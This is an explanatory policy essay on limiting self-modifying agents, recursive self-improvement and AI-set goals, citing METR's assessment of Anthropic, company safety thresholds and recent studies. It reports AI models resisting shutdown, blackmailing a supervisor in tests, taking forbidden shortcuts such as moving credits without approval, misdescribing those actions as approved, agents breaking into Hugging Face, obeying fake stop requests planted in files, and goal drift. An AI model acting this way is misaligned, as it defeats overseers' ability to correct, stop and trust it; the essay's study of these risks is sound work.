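These steps match the safeguards that *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes as necessary for self-modifying agents: tests on unseen tasks, checks that old abilities still work, separate versions, and rollback.

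Tests give less protection the more attempts an agent gets. If each bad edit has a 2% chance of passing and the agent proposes 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts and regularly replace the hidden test cases.

Rollback can also fail if it restores only part of the agent. Tallam gave a model a cautious description of itself, then replaced it with a decisive one and let the model build up memories under the new description. Its decisiveness score on five risky workplace problems rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the cautious description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the increase remained.

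A follow-up with models from two companies found a similar pattern, but Tallam concedes that almost any extra text might have changed the answers. Either way, the practical advice is to restore the notes and the instructions together, though this will not cancel an order that has already been sent.

### Learning, drift and urgent fixes

Useful learning is a form of self-modification, which is a convincing argument against a total ban. An agent that may not record which wholesaler delivers late, for example, will keep repeating the same mistake. The argument does not rule out a plan that lets agents keep notes freely but tests their other changes to themselves. Developers can often make deeper edits in a laboratory before release. When Liu and colleagues moved their evolved harness to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9% on Polyglot, so a developer could evolve a harness once,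 test it and release it with no further changes allowed. The main loss would be deep changes suited to one user.

Small permitted edits that add up are harder to deal with. Suppose the plan lets the agent raise the price it will accept for an item by 2% per edit. After 35 edits, the acceptable price has doubled (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.0), even though each edit followed the plan. Tallam calls this "compositional drift" and considers it a more typical failure than a sudden turn to bad behaviour.

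The remedy is to compare each new version with the approved version, not only with its predecessor, and to cap the total change. This is easy when the thing changing is a price, but hard when it is a set of instructions, where deleting the word "not" can matter more than rewriting a page. Regularly testing the whole agent against the approved version would catch some of the drift. Tallam would schedule reviews according to the deepest layer that is changing, so an agent that rewrites its tools every night would need checking far more often than one that only takes notes.

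The last objection is that an agent that must wait a week for approval will keep losing money if attackers discover a trick that makes it overpay. But the developer can still send out a fix under a ban on self-editing, and the FDA generally lets device makers close security holes without a new review. The plan could also let the agent immediately make changes that only reduce what it can do, such as blocking a supplier or pausing payments, and have a human review them afterwards. Even these changes can do harm, since a false alarm that blocks the only milk supplier leaves the café without milk. Having these restrictions expire after a day unless someone renews them would limit the damage.

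## Limits on AI that develops its successors

An agent that rewrites its harness still depends on a model that a company trained. AI companies now use their models to help train the next ones, and each new model can take on more of that work. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI builds more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good imagined that this might lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

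No company has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its successor without people. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic paper on the company's progress towards it, explains the main danger. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. If they build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Anthropic also thinks that well-behaved, capable models might solve safety problems that people have not.

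### How the loop works

Inside a company, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. People decide what the next model should do better and which ideas are worth trying.
2. AI agents write the code for the experiments.
3. Agents run the experiments, often many at once, and report the results.
4. People decide which results to trust and what to include in the main training run.
5. The company trains the new model on a large cluster, while agents find and fix faults.
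6. After testing, the company gives the new model to its own staff, and it takes over steps 2, 3 and 5 from the old one.

The loop closes at step 6, which can happen long before the model's public release. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI leads about 26% of the company's research and development and collaborates on 90%. An OpenAI employee described a similar arrangement: AI systems largely handle the training of experimental models, but people direct the experiments.

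### Anthropic's evidence

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

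Staff estimates also support this. In March, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee think, meet and write code four times as fast.

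Controlled tests show more clearly what the models do well. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result is not a reason to expect the same speed-up in a real training run.

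Agents have also run a whole research project for Anthropic, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

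Models are still weakest at judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model can often catch a mistake, but a company that let it overrule people would also lose many good decisions.

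### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how fast the models themselves improve, which code counts and staff surveys do not measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

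Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = rise per year since October 2025 ÷ rise per year from March 2024 to October 2025

A result of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes two years of its earlier progress in one. The answer depends on the method:

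| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% confidence interval for the main analysis is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that the METR team was not unanimous. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger. These figures all concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

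METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought other factors, possibly including hiring, played a large role in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

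Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other things. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

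METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result doesn't seem to reflect their expectations. At least some public evidence supports the doubling, but the 80% share is an informed guess based largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

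### What a doubling implies

If the overall rate of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that. Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one and total progress doubles to four, better methods must contribute three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

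Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which they matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current gain in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic staff put it at about twelvefold in informal polls, although METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

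Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is a reason for doubt. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole process goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at, all the process would go only five times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. But the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching 20 times faster if people do only 5%.

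The Georgetown University research centre CSET held a workshop on these possibilities in July 2025, well before METR's assessment. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, called automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", although participants disagreed on how likely this was.

### Human choices behind the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the term itself and asks what the "self" refers to. A system improves against some signal, such as a test score, and somebody has to choose the signal and decide when to change it. Talk of a machine improving itself hides these choices and the fact that a company has replaced a particular human judgement with a particular automatic check.

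Salvaggio argues that recent gains come mainly from training on tasks with answers that a program can verify, such as code and mathematics. A program can't verify the choice of a research direction in the same way. He cites an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents built working experiments but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. He expects AI systems left in a closed loop to converge on the same ideas.

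Salvaggio is right about the human choices, and Anthropic's tests of judgement support him. His description of METR's assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic" is less well supported, since METR took no money for it. His argument also applies mainly to a loop without people. If METR's estimate is roughly correct, progress has doubled while people still choose the goals, so a government worried about speed can't wait until people stop choosing them. Those choices also give regulators a place to intervene, because a person or company is responsible for each one.

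### Telling routine development from the dangerous kind

A limit would have to exempt ordinary software work. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then using the improved version to make further improvements.

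By this definition, an agent that repairs a crashed training job is doing routine work. The case is harder to classify if the agent invents a better training method, people approve it, and the resulting model then looks for the next method. People are still involved, but each improvement helps produce the next. IST expects the change to come gradually through many such steps rather than through a single breakthrough, so a regulator would have no obvious moment to intervene.

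Krystal Jackson leads *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an initiative to determine which configurations of AI systems need stronger safeguards. IST launched it in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. According to IST's launch announcement, there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, coordinate or pause. The announcement also quotes a Future of Life Institute official who predicts that self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days". METR's estimate of two years of progress in one is far lower.

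One practical test would be whether an AI contribution makes the next research model better at AI research. A company could log every contribution that does and leave out work on billing pages or customer support. The boundary would still be blurred, since a general gain in coding ability helps with both kinds of work.

### Four possible limits

A ban on using any AI in AI research would outlaw tools that programmers have relied on for years. A narrower ban could cover only AI that builds an equal or better system without human approval. This would hardly affect companies today, because people still approve the main decisions. Later, a company could comply by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the AI proposed.

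A company or regulator could set a **threshold**, a level of automation or acceleration at which stricter safeguards begin. AI companies already use this approach. It doesn't restrict routine work, but it relies on measurements as uncertain as METR's. If the threshold were 2, a rule based on the best estimate might take effect too late, because the true figure could already be 3 when the estimate reached 2. A more cautious rule would take effect when the upper end of the plausible range reached the threshold.

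**A cap on compute for automated research.** A cap could slow this research because agents can write code almost for free but need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, cancelling a tenfold gain in labour would take a 90% cut in experiment compute, because √(10 × 0.1) = 1. A mild cap would therefore achieve little. A company could also relabel experiments as product work, and outsiders can find it hard to see how a company divides its computing power, as the check that Anthropic dropped shows. Cheap projects like the $18,000 one would probably fit under any cap.

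**Mandatory human decisions.** A rule could require a named person to approve certain steps, such as starting a large training run, changing the safety tests or letting a new model work on its successor. Approval of the last step matters most because the model would then be helping to build the next one. Waiting until public release would be too late, since a developer could already be using the model this way. People could consider these few decisions properly, which they could not do for thousands of code changes. They would still need evidence that people had helped produce or check. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed code changes, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful but far from enough to replace a human decision.

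Approving a model to start research work would not be enough without continued monitoring of what it does afterwards.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with thresholds for automated AI research. They revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Threshold | Speed-up it specifies |
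|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress reaches a multiple of the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | 2 times |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained faster progress | 5 times the 2024 pace, for several months |
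| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Use of AI has substantially accelerated progress over historical rates | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | None |

A twofold acceleration would meet Anthropic's figure, fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" figure and arguably count as "substantial" at Google DeepMind. The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework commits it to halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's first response is tighter security against theft of the model, along with a safety review that can cover large-scale use inside the company. The tighter security doesn't slow the use of AI to develop its successors.

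Whether Anthropic's models have crossed its threshold is already in dispute. In August 2026 its public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which Brinsa quotes, added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

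By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Her case is reasonable but depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, recent progress is a smaller multiple of it. The dispute shows the weakness of letting a company interpret its own threshold, particularly when it also controls the evidence.

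### What scientists, staff and governments have asked for

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Their statement, whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Requiring assistance as well as approval is stricter than requiring approval alone.

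The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. It left the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers gave examples, including a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not call for one. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the plan would work only internationally and that a badly designed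 version could make things worse. In September, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down.

That month, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
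- UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders' call does not mention self-improvement. Its third request could cover automated research if states chose a threshold for it, but the first is mainly about deployment and might miss a model that a company uses only internally. The original signatories came from countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but none came from the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are. Because the leaders asked states only to "explore" an institution, the Global Call's deadline looks very hard to meet.

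### Restraint by one company or country

Companies argue that stopping alone would achieve little. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. It adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

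But restraint by a leader could also slow its followers. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because the details could help rivals go faster, which implies that rivals learn from the leader's methods. If the leader stopped developing new methods, rivals would have less to learn from. A company with a long enough lead can also pause briefly and stay ahead. With a six-month lead and rivals moving at the same speed, it could stop for three months and still be three months ahead.

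Willison (2026) quotes a more unusual proposal on his blog, that the laboratory with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else may. The frontier would probably keep advancing despite the rule's aim of halting it, because the leader could continue with its staff and older models, and a rival using the best model could overtake it. The rule would still spread power more evenly and make it harder for one company to gain a large lead.

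One objection to restraint is that if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones did not, the United States might lose its lead, with military as well as commercial consequences. Supporters of restraint reply that an uncontrollable system would endanger both countries whichever one built it, and that Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement. Those signatures show some common ground, but scientists can't commit their government. The objection is strong against an open-ended American pause but weak against *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for tools for an international slowdown.

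### Checking that others have slowed down

A mutual slowdown requires each side to detect cheating. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the equipment used for them has many other uses. Automated research may be even harder to detect than training runs, because it can consist of thousands of small experiments that look like any other computing work. Chip controls like Aguirre's would not easily distinguish these experiments from other work.

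Anthropic answers that arms control has overcome difficult verification problems, as with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, though building the trust and the equipment took decades. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic offer a faster starting point. Inspectors could look for contradictions between benchmark scores, computing records and interviews. But Anthropic cooperated with METR and could decline its requests and redact its findings, so METR's work is not evidence that inspectors could catch a company determined to cheat.

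Governments could give inspectors powers that METR lacked. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. Subpoenas would work for American companies, but a foreign company would have to accept inspection under a treaty. The treaty would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

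### Antitrust law

Even companies that trust one another could face legal trouble if they agreed to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to delay better products could qualify. A safety motive may not make the pact legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would endanger the public.

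Conditional promises are legally risky for the same reason. A company may decide by itself to slow down, but if it publicly offers to do so when its rivals do, and they accept, a court might treat that as an agreement. A government rule is the safest way around the problem, because companies that obey a law do not need a pact. US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for such a rule.

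Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, though private parties could still sue. An agreement to share safety tests or report incidents would carry less antitrust risk than one to limit research, because it leaves companies free to compete, but it would also do much less to slow the loop. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a voluntary pause, but it gives companies little reason to avoid cooperating on safety.

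## Limits on goals that an AI sets for itself

A limit on self-set goals would allow an AI system to pursue only goals that a person or organisation had given it. Rules that keep people in charge of AI research are already based on the assumption that people decide what each system is for, and this limit would make that a requirement. Since 2023, Suleyman has included goal-setting among the abilities that worry him. This limit is the hardest of the four to write down, because any agent that makes a plan chooses some goals along the way.

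### One instruction, three kinds of choice

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a month on rented servers and tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill by 20%". The agent may then choose three different things:

- Means: the actions it takes, such as switching off idle servers at night.
- Intermediate goals: conditions it tries to create because they help, such as a full list of servers or administrator access to the billing account.
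- The end: the result that everything else serves, here a monthly bill of $40,000.

Only a new final goal counts as self-set. An agent that could not choose its means or intermediate goals would be an ordinary script, so a workable rule has to leave most of those choices to the agent and use permissions to block the dangerous ones.

A six-word instruction rarely states the whole goal. The company presumably wants the same service for less money. If the agent saves $10,000 by deleting every backup, it has either pursued the company's goal by terrible means or pursued a different goal, the lowest possible bill. Which it has done depends on how many of the company's unstated wishes count as part of the instruction. The instruction also has no stopping point. An agent that reaches $40,000 and carries on to $30,000 may be diligent, or it may have turned a target into a permanent goal.

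Intermediate, or instrumental, goals, which are useful only for reaching another goal, can cause the same confusion. The agent needs administrator access to find waste, but if it tries to keep that access after the job is done, it has started to treat access as a goal in itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a study of simulated trading agents, warns that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal for its main one.

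A longer instruction would remove much of the ambiguity by telling the AI to bring the bill down to $40,000 by 31 March, keep every backup, keep pages loading within two seconds, ask before deleting anything, and then stop.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent with a well-specified goal might still act to gain power. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Having more money and computing power usually helps, as does staying switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. If the argument is right, banning self-set goals would not be enough, because an agent with an approved goal would still have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

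The philosopher Elliott Thornley has made the shutdown part precise, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out his result and criticises the use people make of it. In simplified form, let U be the value an agent expects if it keeps running and P the value it expects if it shuts down. If the agent leaves the off switch alone, someone presses it with probability g. If the agent interferes, the probability falls to f. Interfering therefore gains it

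(g − f) × (U − P)

which is positive whenever the agent prefers to keep running. With g = 0.5, f = 0.1, U = 10 and P = 2, the gain is 3.2.

Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the switch. If training instead made the agent count tampering as a loss of 5, a gain of 3.2 would be too small, and the agent would leave the switch alone. This safeguard isn't secure, because if the agent came to see its task as ten times more valuable, so that U = 100, the gain would be 39.2 and the same training would no longer prevent tampering.

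Thorstad has two main objections to the broader argument. First, agents may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and something that helps with one goal may damage the others. Second, using the argument to predict disaster requires assuming that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hinder most goals (an agent that sells shoes, for example, needs customers), so this prediction requires much stronger assumptions than the coffee example.

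Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. The possibility is enough to justify testing for power-seeking. It is also a reason to prefer goals with a limit and a deadline, since an agent that needs to save $10,000 by 31 March has little use for a growing stock of servers.

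### Blackmail and shutdown tests in 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known tests, which placed 16 models from several companies in fictional firms as email agents. In one scenario, the agent learned from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80% or more. Many models resorted to blackmail even in versions where the firm's plans did not conflict with the goal in the agent's instructions. Those versions come closest to showing a model pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned, its own survival.

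But the scenario pointed strongly towards blackmail, because the emails supplied both the threat and the secret and left few other ways to respond. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or that it was playing a part in a story.

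A second test dealt only with shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

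Thorstad finds the high rates of resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown was more than an interruption. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. The original result is therefore weak evidence of a drive to survive. It is better evidence that an agent might not stop in an emergency, when the person trying to stop it may not word the request that carefully.

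### More realistic tests in 2026

Researchers have since tried to build tests that look like ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, which is close to the cloud-bill example, a team is running out of cloud credits and the agent has to keep the team's services from slowing down. The agent is allowed to scale services back or ask for more credits, but it can also take credits from another team without the approval that the finance department requires.

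The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, including some runs where the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. By changing one condition at a time, the researchers could see what made a difference:

| Change | Effect on the share of runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | Rises from 1.9% to 17.6% |
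| The rules allow the shortcut | Rises by 6.2 percentage points |
| The rules are vague | Rises by 4.8 points |
| The prompt describes success as critical | No change |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it no longer helps | Falls by 7.6 points compared with a useful, permitted one |

The last row supports the idea that usefulness drives the behaviour. In one run with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, took them from another team and wrote that the finance department would "reconcile" the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Some models also misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

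In these cases, the agents used forbidden means to pursue a goal they had been given. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, and in 74 of the 83 cases where the record clearly showed a shortcut taken for the task, the agent had tried the official route first. OpenAI's agents were also pursuing an assigned goal when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, pointed out in a September interview that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. That looks more like instrumental convergence than anything in the office tasks.

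*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to shutdown requests, using a method that can be applied to a recording of any agent at work. The researchers cut the recording at some point, insert a request to stop, and see what the model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that proves the request came from its operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

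With the signature check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran tests without the check, and others in which they hid a fake stop request in a file the agent read. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Obeyed a fake request |
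|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Ignoring an unsigned stop request can be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests but also nearly all the fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy for both operators and attackers to stop. The signature check reduced failures for most models, so adding one is an easy improvement for operators to make.

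In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents tried to finish their work before stopping. When Kimi K3 received a warning about its token budget that included an order to stop, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Qwen ignored 18% of plain requests to stop immediately in those sessions, which suggests that the 2025 problem was not just the result of one badly worded test.

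### Goal drift

An agent can also drift gradually from its original goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* had agents manage a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could read its history, they often adopted its new direction. If a company moves a long task from a cheap model to a better one, the better model could therefore continue the first one's mistake.

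Another cause is summarization. When an agent's history gets too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this compression can silently erase information with safety implications. If the summary leaves out "keep every backup", the cloud agent will carry on with a cheaper and more dangerous version of its job without having chosen to change it.

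*Inherited Goal Drift* points out that current agents cannot hold a goal for long, which limits how far they could pursue a deceptive plan. An agent that never drifted would not have this limit. Its persistence would make it more useful if it had the right goal, but would also make a wrong goal harder to deal with.

None of this research shows a model inventing a lasting goal from scratch and pursuing it in ordinary use. Most of the evidence concerns agents that were given a goal and then cheated, carried on too long or lost part of the instruction. A rule that covered only self-set goals would miss most of the misbehaviour that researchers have recorded.

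### Bans on full autonomy and long-term planning

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank systems by how much the model decides, from a model whose output has no effect on the program's flow to one that can write and run new code of its own. They argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, so developers should not build systems at the last level. They cite false alarms in nuclear warning systems, where people prevented disaster by checking what the computers had reported.

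A ban on agents running code they write is easier to check than a ban on self-set goals, because an inspector can read the harness to see whether it lets the agent run such code. But coding agents now do this routinely, often inside a sandbox, and a ban that covered them would outlaw some of the most widely used agents. If the ban covered only code that runs outside human-set limits, inspectors would again have to judge those limits one by one.

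Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should control the resources needed to make them. These agents learn through rewards to choose actions with good long-term results. A sufficiently capable one might find that the surest way to keep receiving rewards is to stop people from interfering. Testing would not establish whether it was safe, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well until release, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would itself be dangerous.

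The argument about testing is strong, because models do sometimes recognise tests and some of this year's tests ended in attacks on real companies. The proposal is weaker on its capability threshold, because someone would have to judge whether an agent is "sufficiently capable" before it exists. It would also be hard to decide which agents count as long-term planners, since language models learn mostly from text, then from rewards on increasingly long tasks, and so develop long-term planning gradually.

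### AI without goals, or with a narrow purpose

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The company with the large cloud bill could ask what would happen if it deleted a group of servers. The system might put the chance of losing customer data at 4%, and a person would decide whether to delete the servers.

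They also suggest using it as a guard that checks the actions of ordinary agents. The guard would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a chosen threshold. Because the guard would have no goals of its own, it should have no reason to let another system misbehave.

The main difficulty is that a short program could turn the answers into actions. It would query the AI for the step most likely to lower the bill, carry out that step and repeat, which is roughly how any agent works. A safe Scientist AI would therefore still need rules about who may connect it to tools. It would also have to compete with products that do the work themselves, which many buyers would prefer.

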